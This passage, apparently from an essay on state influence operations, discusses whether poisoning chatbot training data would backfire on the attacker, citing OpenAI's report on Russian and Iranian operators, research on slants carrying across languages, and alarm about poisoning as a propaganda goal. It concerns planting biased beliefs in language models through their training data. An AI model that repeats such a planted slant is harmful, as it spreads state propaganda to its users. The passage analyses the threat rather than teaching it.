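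A poisoned model could also hurt the attacker's own side. The Russian and Iranian operators in OpenAI's report used ChatGPT themselves. Officials, scientists and companies in the attacker's country may use the same chatbots as the target population, or domestic ones trained on much of the same public web. Waight and colleagues found that a slant learned from Chinese text partly carried over into other languages, so an attacker could not count on confining the damage to foreigners.

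How much this deters an attacker depends on the message. A government that already tells its own citizens that a war is going well loses nothing if their chatbots repeat the claim. It has far more to lose from a chatbot that makes people paranoid or terrified, or gives dangerous advice, because its own population could suffer too. If people widely stopped trusting chatbots, the attacker would also lose the trust that made poisoning attractive.

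Alarm about poisoning can do some of this damage even if no poisoning occurs. The SDA used Western fear of Doppelgänger as proof of its importance, and according to a message in the 2026 leak, one goal of its influence campaigns was to maintain Russia's image as a superpower. Exaggerated reports of poisoned chatbots would serve that goal. They could also make people reject accurate answers, as the warnings did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, even if the models had learned nothing false.
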